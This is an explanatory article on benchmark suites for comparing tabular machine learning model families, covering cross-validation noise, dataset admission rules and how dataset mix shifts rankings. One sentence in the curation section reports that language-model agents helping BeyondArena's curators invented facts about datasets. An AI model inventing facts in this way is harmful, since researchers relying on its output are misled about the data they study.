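# Benchmark suites for comparing families of machine learning models across many datasets

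## What it means to compare learning algorithms across datasets

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of datasets, with rules for splitting the data and for tuning, scoring and ranking models. Researchers use these suites to compare learning algorithms, the procedures that turn training data into a predictor. The best-studied suites hold tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a bank transaction, and one column holds the value to predict. The task is classification if that value is a category and regression if it is a number.

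People use benchmark suites to decide which kind of model to try first on a new dataset. They can't tell from the new dataset alone, so they look at how the candidates did on other datasets and hope that the pattern carries over. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, stated the problem formally: given two learning algorithms and data from several domains, which will produce more accurate classifiers on examples from new domains? He thought this was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning, and left it to future research.

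### Trained predictors and learning algorithms

Dietterich distinguished questions about learning algorithms from easier questions about single predictors. He gave the example of a company that trains a classifier on a large set of blood cells labeled by an expert, then builds it into every instrument it sells. Only that classifier's accuracy matters. In his other example, a company sells an email program with a junk-mail filter that keeps relearning from the messages each user flags, so it has to choose a learning algorithm that will do well on training sets that do not exist yet. People who consult a benchmark ranking are in the email company's position, since they will train the top-ranked algorithm on their own data.

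Papers often make a claim about a learning algorithm but support it with evidence about a single fitted model. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) describes a typical case, in which a paper states that logistic regression performs well on some problem and supports this only with the test score of one fitted model.

To make the difference exact, let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions (for instance 0 for a correct class and 1 for a wrong one). The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on a new row $(x, y)$ from the same source as the training data:

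$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

A learning algorithm $A$ produces a different predictor for each training set $D$ and each random seed $\xi$, the number that fixes internal random choices such as a neural network's starting weights. Its expected risk at training size $n$ is the average over all of them:

$$R_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\,\xi}\big[R(A(D, \xi))\big], \qquad D \text{ a random training set of } n \text{ rows}$$

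Suppose logistic regression, fitted to three different samples of 1,000 patients, gives predictors with true error rates, or risks, of 10%, 11% and 15%. The algorithm's expected risk at $n = 1{,}000$ is the average risk over all possible samples of that size, about 12% if these three are typical. The definition includes the training size because an algorithm that does better than another with 500 rows can do worse with 500,000.

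### Four families of models

Linear models, including logistic regression, multiply each column by a learned weight and add up the products. They take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they cannot represent curved relationships or interactions between columns unless someone supplies these as extra columns.

A decision tree sorts rows into groups by yes-or-no conditions such as "income above 40,000" and predicts one value per group. Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The common implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

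Neural networks pass the columns through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts all the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss. The usual neural network for tables is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and RealMLP and TabM are recent, carefully engineered versions of it.

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the labels of the other rows without retraining. This is called in-context learning. The best-known series of these models are TabPFN and TabICL.

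### Cross-validation, overfitting and tuning

Nobody can compute an expected risk exactly, because it is an average over data that nobody has. Cross-validation estimates it from a single table. With 1,000 rows and five folds, the researcher shuffles the rows, splits them into five folds of 200, trains the algorithm on four folds and measures the loss on the fifth. The researcher repeats this with each of the other folds left out, training from scratch every time, and averages the five scores. Each row is tested once, on a predictor that was not trained on it. Strictly, the result is an estimate for training sets of 800 rows. Applying it to 1,000 rows assumes that performance changes smoothly with training size, which Dietterich says holds in most applications.

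Researchers hold rows out because models can overfit. A decision tree that can keep splitting until every training row is in its own group will reproduce the training labels perfectly, including errors and chance variation, and may do badly on new rows. Most algorithms have settings that limit overfitting, such as the smallest group a tree may form. These settings are hyperparameters, which are fixed before training starts. Tuning means trying many values and keeping whichever scores best on validation rows, which the researcher keeps out of training for that purpose.

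Overfitting also happens during tuning. The best of 200 settings is probably a good one, but it is also somewhat lucky on those particular validation rows, so its validation score overstates its performance. A trustworthy score has to come from test rows that played no part in the tuning. Careful benchmarks therefore set the test rows aside in an outer split and tune on inner splits of the remaining rows. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 51 tables, tries one default and 200 random settings for most algorithms and evaluates each setting with eight-fold cross-validation inside every outer training set.

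In such a comparison, hyperparameter tuning counts as part of the learning algorithm. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) defines expected risk for the whole pipeline, including the search. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) concludes that a search which uses only training rows therefore needs no correction afterwards. If an algorithm tends to choose configurations that did well in the search by chance, its test scores already reflect the harm, and anyone who trains it will suffer it too.

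### The results matrix

Running several algorithms on several datasets gives a results matrix, with one row per algorithm, one column per dataset and an estimated score in each cell. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives a small example that compares two versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 on fourteen datasets. One version has no minimum leaf size, and the other tunes the minimum by five-fold cross-validation inside the training data. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Five of the fourteen columns are enough to show the pattern.

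| | Lymphography | Wine | Liver disorders | Mushroom | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, no minimum | 0.775 | 0.957 | 0.661 | 1.000 | 0.599 |
| C4.5, tuned | 0.838 | 0.978 | 0.668 | 1.000 | 0.591 |
| Difference | +0.063 | +0.021 | +0.007 | 0.000 | −0.008 |

Tuning helped on ten of the fourteen datasets, hurt on two and made no difference on two. There are two separate reasons to doubt a count like this.

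One is noise within each dataset. The loss of 0.008 on breast cancer might have turned into a gain if Demšar had shuffled the rows differently. Dietterich attributes such noise to the choice of test rows, the choice of training rows, the algorithm's internal randomness, and mislabelled rows. If a predictor is right 80% of the time, the choice of 200 test rows alone gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or 2.8 percentage points.

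Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources on five deep-learning tasks involving images, text and protein binding. They varied each source 200 times while keeping everything else fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance in scores. A network's starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search contributed about as much as the starting weights. The combined variation was of the same order as the improvements that successive papers had reported on the same tasks. Many researchers vary only the starting weights when they repeat an experiment, so they miss the largest source of variation.

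The other doubt concerns the choice of datasets. Even with perfect measurements, tuning would help a lot on lymphography and hardly at all on mushroom, and a different set of fourteen datasets would have given a different tally. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, account for both doubts in one model. On each dataset the two algorithms have a true difference in performance, the average one would find by drawing many fresh samples of that dataset's size, training both algorithms on each and testing them on a very large test set. These true differences vary around an overall mean, and cross-validation measures each with some error.

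A simplified version of this model gives a useful piece of arithmetic. Write $b$ for the standard deviation of the true differences between datasets and $w$ for the standard deviation of the measurement error within a dataset, taken as equal everywhere. The two are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over $N$ independent datasets divides the sum by $N$:

$$\text{variance of the average difference} = \frac{b^2 + w^2}{N}$$

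Say $b$ is 3 percentage points, $w$ is 2 points and the suite has 25 datasets. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.72 points. Repeating the splits many times shrinks $w$, though Eve and colleagues point out that some of it always remains because every split reuses the same finite set of rows. Even if $w$ fell to zero, the standard error would only come down to 0.60. Doubling the number of datasets, with no extra splits at all, brings it to 0.51. For this reason Demšar insists that the sample size in a comparison across datasets is the number of datasets, whatever the number of rows or folds. (The formula also assumes that the datasets are something like a random draw from the problems people care about, and no suite has been able to arrange that.)

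*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets in which the small ones go through up to 60 outer splits. Using only one split per dataset would cut computing about ninefold. In TabArena, this shortcut gives a comparable ranking on average because measurement errors on different datasets largely cancel. This cancellation doesn't help when comparing models on a single dataset. *Beyond IID* found win rates per dataset 2.3 times more stable with a carefully chosen subset of the splits than with the first split alone. One split per dataset is therefore adequate for an overall ranking but a poor basis for claims about a particular dataset.

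The choice of datasets can change which algorithm ranks first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers algorithms that learn to control a system from recorded data, where each "dataset" is a control task paired with a set of recordings. It drew 8,000 random subsets of 10 to 20 such pairs from its full suite and searched them for favourable rankings. Three of the subsets, two with 12 pairs and one with 10, each put a different algorithm clearly in first place. Subsets of this size are ordinary, and a well-known earlier study in the field used 12 pairs. Larger subsets agreed more closely with the full suite. Because the three subsets came from a deliberate search, they show what an author looking for a favourable result could find. A typical random subset would mislead less.

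### From shared files to maintained suites

In 1987 David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, set up an ftp archive of datasets that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. According to UCI (2019), he wanted a place for people studying supervised learning to share datasets and descriptions of them, and he waited until he had at least 25 datasets before publicising it. The repository now holds 690.

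Even with a shared collection of datasets, each author could choose which ones to use. Demšar reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference, 1999 to 2003, and found 174 that compared models in a relevant way. In most years, fewer than half of them used any statistical procedure for the overall comparison. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017), in *OpenML Benchmarking Suites*, complained that authors often did not explain how they had chosen their datasets, which versions they had used or how they had preprocessed them. They proposed fixing both the list of datasets and the evaluation conditions, including training and test splits, on OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and experiments. A revision of their paper introduced OpenML-CC18, with 72 classification datasets of 500 to 100,000 rows. Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017), in *PMLB*, released another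 curated suite around the same time.

Erickson and colleagues observed that when later work exposed a flaw in a benchmark, usually nobody fixed it, and the benchmark's models became outdated. They built TabArena as versioned software with a standing team of maintainers and a public leaderboard, and started it with 16 models and about 25 million training runs. TabArena began with tables for which a random split is appropriate. BeyondArena, which runs on the same software, adds tables where the test rows come from a later period or from unseen groups, such as new hospitals. Both are in current use. *TabAbax* (2026), the report on a foundation model from November 2026, tests the model on both and counts 27 datasets above 100,000 rows in BeyondArena and 2 in TabArena.

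### What a fair comparison requires

All algorithms in a comparison need the same data and the same splits. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends an identical evaluation protocol within any one analysis. Shared splits remove some noise, since an unusually hard test set then lowers every algorithm's performance. Results from different papers often don't meet this condition. Erickson and colleagues found benchmarks that used the same name and source for a dataset but different preprocessing, columns or even targets, which makes it invalid to compare their scores on that dataset.

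Each algorithm also has to run at its proper strength, which can conflict with treating them all identically. In TabArena, CatBoost ranks first when every algorithm gets ordinary tuning, but TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP overtake it when each algorithm may also average the predictions of several tuned configurations (post-hoc ensembling). Erickson and colleagues let foundation models use the validation rows as extra labelled input, as their developers recommend, and ran TabPFNv2 only on tables within its limit of 10,000 training rows. They worked with the models' developers to get such details right, and some of TabArena's maintainers develop models themselves. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026), a newsletter overview in which a foundation model leads all single models on TabArena, does not suggest foul play but would prefer an independent referee. That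 seems preferable, although an outsider who ran the models badly would produce a worse ranking.

Finally, the mix of datasets has to match the claim. On BeyondArena, foundation models beat or matched everything else on 70% of the 142 tables and clearly lost on 42. A suite with more million-row tables would have produced a lower share. Only two properties of the tables were significantly related to the foundation models' rank: having more than 100,000 training rows, and having test rows from groups absent from the training data. So a person with 3,000 rows about unrelated customers has good reason to try a foundation model first, but someone who has patient records from ten hospitals and needs predictions for an eleventh would do better to start with tuned boosted trees or a tuned neural network.

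## Which datasets are admitted to a suite

Suite builders start from datasets that others have published. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues pooled the datasets of 13 earlier benchmark studies, which list about 1,600 datasets in total, under 1,053 different names. *SelectArena* (2026), a suite for comparing methods that choose which columns of a table to use, started with 368 candidates from 73 articles.

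Borrowing from earlier lists keeps old datasets in circulation. Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, collected 187 classification datasets from recent papers on deep learning for tables and from two popular suites. Half were more than 20 years old and none was newer than 2021. The two most common were Covertype, from 1998, and Adult, from 1996. They then sorted the datasets by age and ranked 11 algorithms on ten neighbouring datasets at a time. On datasets from 1998 to 2012, four different tree ensembles ranked first at different points, and on those from around 2014 the best algorithm was arguably a neural network. Part of this variation is noise, because each ranking used only ten datasets.

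BeyondArena searched more widely, re-examining 304 of TabArena's candidate datasets, adding the datasets from seven benchmarks that include text columns or non-random test sets, and then browsing public repositories, competition sites and government websites for new ones.

### What a script can check

Erickson and colleagues say they could automate only two of their filters, the size limits and the removal of duplicates. Removing duplicates still took some manual work, because a script that matches names after lowercasing them and stripping hyphens and underscores misses a dataset that two studies list under different names. According to *Beyond IID*, users often re-upload datasets to OpenML and Kaggle under new names without crediting the source, and Kaggle's upvotes and medals may encourage them to hide the source. The curators had to trace each candidate to its origin, sometimes by comparing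 its column statistics with those of well-known datasets from the same field.

Duplicate datasets cause one problem to be counted several times. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2017) presented the forerunner of OpenML-CC18, a suite of 100 classification datasets. Six of them describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits, each with a different set of measurements, so an algorithm that happens to suit those digits gets credit for them six times.

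The opposite problem is one name that covers several datasets. Kohli and colleagues found two versions of a physics dataset, one with 11 million rows and one much smaller, and papers often call both "Higgs". A third Higgs dataset comes from a Kaggle competition. The FICO credit data also exist in several variants under one name. Kohli and colleagues recommend citing a unique identifier, such as an OpenML dataset number. Bischl and colleagues build their suites from OpenML tasks, which specify the target column and the score as well as the dataset.

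### What needs a person

Most of the remaining checks concern where a table came from and what people use it for, which the file itself seldom shows.

Curators first ask whether the prediction would be useful to anyone. Some tables come from surveys that were not meant for prediction, and in others the label follows from a formula. In the balance-scale dataset, the columns give the weights and distances on the two sides of a scale, and the label records which way it tips. An algorithm that does well on this dataset has learned a multiplication rule, which is weak evidence of how it would do on customer records.

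Then they ask whether the data are really tabular. Anyone can store an image as a table with one column per pixel, and Kohli and colleagues found the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10 among their 187 datasets. They argue that curators should classify a dataset by its content, whatever its storage format, and that the field should stop using images and video as tables because specialised networks do far better on the raw data. Features that experts extract from other raw data are harder to judge. Kohli and colleagues note that tabular methods on such features remain competitive for brain recordings and particle detection. Erickson and colleagues excluded all such data from TabArena because they felt unable to judge each case without experts in the field. BeyondArena's curators instead read the recent literature on each application and kept a dataset if tabular models were still competitive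 there.

Preprocessing can spoil a dataset beyond repair. Some publishers replace the original columns with principal components, which are weighted combinations of columns with weights computed from all the rows. Any later test set has then already influenced the features that the model trains on, and nobody can undo this without the original data. A column can also give away the answer, for example if hospital staff fill it in only after the diagnosis. (Random splits can leak information too when rows are ordered in time or belong to groups, a problem of splitting that comes up later.)

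Curators exclude a few more datasets for licensing or ethical reasons. Erickson and colleagues had to leave out several promising datasets because of the default licence of Kaggle competitions. BeyondArena includes Kaggle data and comes with published code that rebuilds each table from its source. Erickson and colleagues also excluded the Boston Housing data on ethical grounds. Kohli and colleagues list Adult, the second most used dataset in their collection, among those that researchers have retired and should stop using.

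Erickson and colleagues think that automatic dataset curation currently gives more biased results than careful manual work, because repositories lack the necessary metadata. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) similarly reports that repositories often don't record which validation strategy suits a dataset or what score a good baseline reaches on it. BeyondArena's curators tried using language-model agents to work out missing metadata, but they invented facts and made poor judgments. The agents were most helpful for filling in forms from notes that people had written. A stronger agent might be better at tracing sources, but it couldn't recover information that was never documented.

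### From a thousand candidates to 51 and 142

Erickson and colleagues report how many datasets each filter removed:

| Reason for removal from TabArena | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with distinct names | | 1,053 |
| Duplicate or near-duplicate | 491 | 562 |
| Not tabular in origin (images, forecasting, audio, text, control) | 135 | 427 |
| No real prediction task | 123 | 304 |
| Too small (142), poor data quality (32), licence (9) | 183 | 121 |
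| Random split unsuitable | 70 | 51 |

Nearly half of the candidates were duplicates, and 9% of the 562 distinct datasets were admitted. Two authors checked the datasets by hand and stopped checking each one as soon as it clearly failed a criterion, so the table records only the first reason they noticed. For example, a very small dataset of image features may be listed only as an image problem. The later rows therefore probably understate how common their defects are.

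BeyondArena kept 142 of 1,128 candidate datasets, or 12.6%. The main reasons for rejection were again duplicates, data that did not represent a real application, and data that was not collected for prediction. The share is higher than TabArena's in large part because the limits are looser. TabArena requires 500 to 250,000 training rows and a task suited to a random split. BeyondArena accepts datasets with as few as 100 training rows, includes very large tables by sampling from them, and has no such rule about splits.

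Four people judged datasets for BeyondArena. At least two of them reviewed 51% of the selected datasets, and one person alone approved each of the rest, although the team discussed contested cases. There is some evidence of how often a second review changes the decision, because BeyondArena's curators re-examined TabArena's 51 datasets and removed two. One was anneal, which was trivial because every model reached perfect accuracy on it, although Erickson and colleagues had reported that none of TabArena's final datasets was trivial. The other was a diabetes dataset about the Pima people of Arizona, over which a historian had raised ethical concerns in 2017. Two reversals in 51 is a decent record, but several of the same people worked on both suites, and an independent team might have disagreed more.

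### How earlier suites fare under TabArena's criteria

Erickson and colleagues also counted how many datasets from each earlier benchmark meet their criteria. The rows below include the AutoML benchmark, which tests tools that choose and tune algorithms automatically; OpenML-CTR23, a suite of tables for regression; TALENT, a collection of 300 tables; and TabReD, designed to test predictions for a later period.

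| Benchmark | Datasets | Meet TabArena's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 |
| AutoML benchmark | 104 | 15 |
| OpenML-CTR23 | 35 | 8 |
| TALENT | 300 | 39 |
| Kohli and colleagues | 187 | 17 |
| TabReD | 8 | 0 |

Sound datasets can fail a suite's admission rules, so the last column does not measure quality. All eight TabReD datasets fail because they need test rows from a later period, and TabArena's first version accepts only tasks with random splits. Once BeyondArena allowed temporal tasks, its curators went back to TabReD for candidates. The minimum size also excludes sound datasets. TabArena counts only training rows and holds out a third of each table, so a dataset needs about 750 rows in all, and a carefully documented medical study with 400 patients fails.

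OpenML-CC18's own rules already exclude time-ordered and grouped data, so most of its 63 rejected datasets were probably rejected for their content, such as digit images, or for being slightly too small.

### The rules of OpenML-CC18

Bischl and colleagues started from all verified, publicly licensed datasets on OpenML up to mid-2018. A script can check most of their basic rules.

| Rule | Reason given |
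|---|---|
| 500 to 100,000 rows | Models can train on almost any computer |
| Fewer than 5,000 columns, after giving every category its own 0/1 column | Avoids most memory problems |
| At least 20 rows in every class | Ten-fold cross-validation needs some in each fold |
| Smallest class more than 5% of the size of the largest | Strong imbalance needs special methods and scores |
| No sparse data (tables stored as mostly zeros) | Some models handle them badly |
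| No time order or groups among the rows | Standard libraries often lack the right splits |

Bischl and colleagues also removed artificial datasets, subsets of larger datasets, datasets with an altered target and datasets without a traceable source. Erickson and colleagues classify CC18 as a suite without manual curation. That seems harsh, because Bischl and colleagues describe months of inspecting and correcting datasets by hand. They also list their own mistakes. The electricity dataset has time-related columns, balance-scale is artificial, and the MNIST digits need splits that keep each writer's digits together. CC18 is still in use, and OpenML's documentation treats it as the reference suite.

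The reasons in the table are mostly about convenience, since they favor datasets that ordinary software of 2018 could process without special care. This has side effects on the ranking. The limit of 5,000 columns counts the 0/1 columns created from categories, so it removes tables in which a column has thousands of categories, such as postcodes or product numbers. CatBoost has a built-in method for such columns, but linear models and plain neural networks usually need the 0/1 columns. The limit therefore helps these models by removing the tables on which they would struggle most. The cap of 100,000 rows probably helps tabular foundation models, because tuned trees and networks currently beat them on larger tables.

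CC18 also excludes datasets that are too easy. Bischl and colleagues removed any dataset that a single column or a single yes-or-no split classifies perfectly, and any on which a decision tree reaches 100% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. Mushroom, on which both versions of C4.5 scored 1.000 in Demšar's example, is the kind of dataset they meant to exclude. It was in the OpenML100, which had no such rule. Excluding easy datasets is sensible, since a dataset that every algorithm solves can't separate them. But the rule tests only trees, and no model can beat a perfect score, so every dataset it removes is a tie or a win for trees. No matching rule removes datasets that a linear model or a neural network solves perfectly. This biases the suite slightly against tree-based models, though how much depends on how many of the removed datasets were ties, which Bischl and colleagues don't report.

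Later suites handle this more evenly. In the AutoML benchmark, whether a dataset counts as easy depends on the results of many kinds of algorithm. In TabArena, a dataset is trivial if any model in the comparison is consistently perfect or if several share exactly the same top score. *Beyond IID* drops a dataset only if all the models, untuned, consistently get the same better-than-random score. That is the safest of these rules for comparing families, because it removes only datasets on which the models tie.

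Admission rules also depend on a suite's purpose. The AutoML benchmark drops CC18's limits on rows, columns and class imbalance because its designers expect automatic tools to cope with such complications. *SelectArena* requires at least ten columns because choosing columns is pointless when a table has only a few.

### Many datasets or well-chosen ones

The statistical argument for large collections is strong. Adding datasets reduces the standard error of an average difference, as calculated earlier, and makes the ranking more stable. Kohli and colleagues ranked their 11 algorithms on random subsets of the 187 datasets and found that the rankings from small subsets often contradicted one another. Yet 63% of the papers they reviewed used between two and ten classification datasets in their main experiments. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that their strict criteria drastically cut the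 number of datasets in their suite, and they ask for help finding more to increase its diversity and statistical power.

Fifty-one datasets are also too few for some questions. *Revisiting Metafeatures to Explain Model Differences on Tabular Data* used TabArena's results to test which properties of a dataset explain the performance gap between neural networks and trees. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of properties tested. Perhaps no simple property matters, but the study could also have missed a moderate effect with so few datasets.

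The counterargument is that extra datasets help only if they resemble the problems people care about. Suppose a suite has 300 datasets and 39 of them are realistic. Boosted trees lead by 1 percentage point on those 39 and trail by 1 point on the other 261. Their average over the whole suite is

$$\frac{39 \times 1 - 261 \times 1}{300} = -0.74 \text{ points.}$$

With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 3 points between datasets and 2 within, the standard error is about $\sqrt{13/300} = 0.21$, so the suite would give strong evidence for the wrong conclusion, that trees are worse. The 39 realistic datasets alone would give the right answer, +1, but with a standard error of $\sqrt{13/39} = 0.58$, too large for a cautious researcher to call the difference clear. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much the rejected datasets differ from the others in which family they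 favour. If they don't differ, rejecting them only wastes information.

Curation depends on judgment, and informed people disagree. Erickson and colleagues excluded simulated data such as the Higgs collisions for consistency. *Beyond IID* counts such simulations as real applications but leaves them out because physics has its own benchmarks. Curators may also have a stake in the results. One of the two people who led TabArena's curation is a co-author of TabPFNv2, a foundation model that did very well on the suite's smaller tables. There is no sign that this affected the choices, and he later led the curation of BeyondArena, which exposed the weaknesses of such models on large and grouped data. Both teams publish their notes on each dataset, so outsiders can challenge a decision. An automatic rule involves choices too, but anyone can rerun it, and its author can't easily change it to suit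 a single dataset.

The curated suites seem to be better evidence for claims about practical use, mainly because so many of the rejected candidates were duplicates or images, which nobody would defend keeping. The case for exclusion is weaker for the 142 datasets that TabArena removed as too small. Many came from textbooks and tutorials, but small tables are common in medicine, and BeyondArena's lower minimum size readmits some of them.

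### What the datasets are a sample of

The standard errors above treat the datasets as a random draw from the problems people care about. No suite can make such a draw, because no one has a list of all the tables people want predictions for. A dataset reaches a suite because someone collected it, was free to publish it and uploaded it, and other researchers then found it convenient. Most banks and hospitals keep their records private. BeyondArena's curators searched for new data by popularity, task and field of application, which gives variety but not known proportions.

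Erickson and colleagues call TabArena representative of real-world tasks. This is true in the sense that each table resembles something a practitioner might have to predict, but it doesn't mean that the mix of tables matches the mix of problems in the world. In BeyondArena, medical tables tend to be small and financial ones are several orders of magnitude larger, so adding a few tables from either field would also change the balance of sizes. *Beyond IID* acknowledges that its overall leaderboard gives some kinds of data too much weight and others too little.

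This affects what "better in general" can mean. If the claim is that algorithm A beats algorithm B on average over these particular 51 datasets, the only uncertainty comes from measurement error within each dataset. With the standard deviations used above, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{51} = 0.28$ points. If the claim is about new datasets, the differences between datasets add uncertainty and raise the standard error to $\sqrt{13/51} = 0.50$. Even this larger figure assumes that the new datasets are selected in the same way as the old ones. If a user's problems differ systematically from published data, no standard error computed from the suite will reflect that, and adding more datasets of the same kind won't help.

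Users can compare their own table with the admission rules. For example, suppose a lender wants to predict next year's defaults from two million past loans. TabArena's first version would exclude the lender's table because it is too large and because it is ordered in time. A TabArena ranking is therefore weak evidence for that lender, and results on the large and temporal tables in BeyondArena are a better guide.

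## How the mix of dataset sizes, types and difficulty shapes the ranking

A suite's overall result is a weighted average over kinds of dataset, and the weights are the proportions in which the curators admitted them. Suppose a model family wins 70% of its comparisons on small datasets and 30% on large ones. If a share $p$ of the suite is small, the family's overall win rate is

$$W = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1 - p)$$

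The family wins 60% of the time in a suite where three quarters of the datasets are small, but only 40% of the time in one where a quarter are small. The ranking reverses even though the models behave identically in both suites. For a user with a small table, the family's chance of winning is 70% in either case. A user who expects a mixture of tables can put their own $p$ into the formula if the suite reports results for small and large datasets separately.

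BeyondArena's curators extended TabArena by keeping 49 of its datasets and adding 20 new ones that also fit its limits on size and splits. *Beyond IID* reports that foundation models dominate on the 49, but RealMLP beats them on the 20. Several of the new datasets are close to the upper size limit, and many have a lot of columns or categorical columns with many different values. Twenty datasets is a small sample, but the two collections gave different winners even though they meet nearly the same written rules.

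### Datasets that separate the models

Researchers use "difficulty" for two properties of a dataset. One is how much lower the best model's error is than that of a simple baseline, such as a linear model. The other is how much the competing models differ in performance, for instance the gap between the best and worst.

A dataset can leave plenty of room for improvement over a simple model and still show no spread among the stronger ones. If a linear model is wrong on 30% of rows and every boosted tree and neural network is wrong on 10%, the dataset shows that linear models are inadequate but doesn't help rank trees against networks. Spread therefore matters more for comparing families, and it has to be large compared with the noise in the scores.

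Two of BeyondArena's datasets differ in how reliably they rank models. The errors below are one minus the AUC, for tuned and ensembled models. On Amazon's records of employee access requests, CatBoost has an error of 0.118 and random forest has 0.172. Each model's error varies between splits with a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.010, so the gap is more than five times as large as the standard deviations. On a Kaggle dataset about which shoppers will become repeat customers, the best model (TabM) has an error of 0.348 and the worst (a linear model) has 0.375, a gap smaller than the standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.047. Some test periods are hard for every model, so these standard deviations overstate the noise in the differences between models. Even so, the order of the models on this dataset is probably mostly luck.

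Datasets on which all models tie add little to a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on 80% of 30 datasets that separate them, and the suite also has 20 on which they tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.5}{50} = 68\%$$

Adding 20 datasets on which all the models tie leaves their order unchanged and shrinks the margin between them, and the researcher has to run 20 more datasets. Near-ties do more harm, because chance decides the order of the models and any method that counts wins or ranks gives that order as much weight as a clear victory. Still, if the choice of model makes no difference on 40% of problems, a user would like to know that, and a suite made up only of datasets with large differences between models would hide it.

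Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, puts both ideas in one formula. The probability that model $m$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Take two models with abilities 0.5 and −0.5 and an item with $a = 1$. If its difficulty is 0, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time. If its difficulty is 4, they succeed 3% and 1% of the time, and it would take a great many such items to tell the models apart.

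*Beyond Accuracy on RelBench* fitted such models to results from RelBench and DBInfer, two suites for prediction from databases with several linked tables, treating each test case as an item. The data covered up to 39 machine learning models on 17 datasets. On 11 of the datasets, the rankings by ability and by accuracy agreed well, with a Spearman correlation above 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation fell to 0.011 on a dataset where all models had nearly the same accuracy, so neither ranking is much use for choosing a model there.

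The formula also suggests that items of medium difficulty are the most informative, and results from benchmarks for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) support this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared the ranking from a subset of tasks with the ranking from the full benchmark. Random subsets matched the full ranking fairly well on average, but their lowest correlation with it was −0.19, on a benchmark called SciCode. With medium-difficulty tasks, the lowest correlation was 0.56, also on SciCode, which has only a few such tasks. However, a task's difficulty is known only after some agents have attempted it, and a different set of agents would give a different estimate.

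### BeyondArena's twelve sub-benchmarks

BeyondArena compares 27 entries made from 11 models, both on the whole suite and on 11 overlapping parts of it. Foundation models run only with default settings, while the other models run untuned, tuned with 25 random configurations, and tuned with post-hoc ensembling. The table shows the entry with the best mean rank in each part. The last column gives the share of the 351 pairs of entries that differed significantly in a statistical test.

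| Sub-benchmark | Datasets | Leader | Family | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | RealMLP | Neural network | 74% |
| Random split (IID) | 103 | TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 76% |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP | Neural network | 44% |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP | Neural network | 5% |
| Tiny (100 to 1,000 training rows) | 52 | TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 46% |
| Small (1,000 to 10,000) | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 61% |
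| Medium (10,000 to 100,000) | 30 | RealMLP | Neural network | 56% |
| Large (100,000 or more) | 22 | RealMLP | Neural network | 56% |
| Up to 100 columns | 91 | TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 72% |
| More than 100 columns | 51 | RealMLP | Neural network | 59% |
| With text columns | 16 | RealMLP | Neural network | 24% |
| With a column of over 50 categories | 30 | CatBoost | Boosted trees | 59% |

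Wherever RealMLP or CatBoost ranks first, it is the tuned and ensembled version. The rankings in the grouped row are not very reliable below first place, because with 18 datasets the test could distinguish only 18 of the 351 pairs.

Foundation models lead on the random-split datasets, which make up nearly three quarters of the suite, but RealMLP is first overall. TabICLv2 wins outright on the equivalent of 33 datasets and RealMLP on only 10. However, TabICLv2 does badly on some of the others, so its mean rank is worse, at 9.5 compared with 7.2 for RealMLP.

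The choice of size classes also affects the conclusions. *Beyond IID* rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best entry gets 0 and the worst gets 1. On this scale, foundation models average 0.18 on tiny datasets, 0.14 on small, 0.21 on medium and 0.53 on large ones. Only the jump to large is statistically significant, and *Beyond IID* concludes that foundation models fall behind at about 100,000 rows. But that is the border between the medium and large classes, and the four averages could be much the same if the decline began at 60,000 or 200,000 rows.

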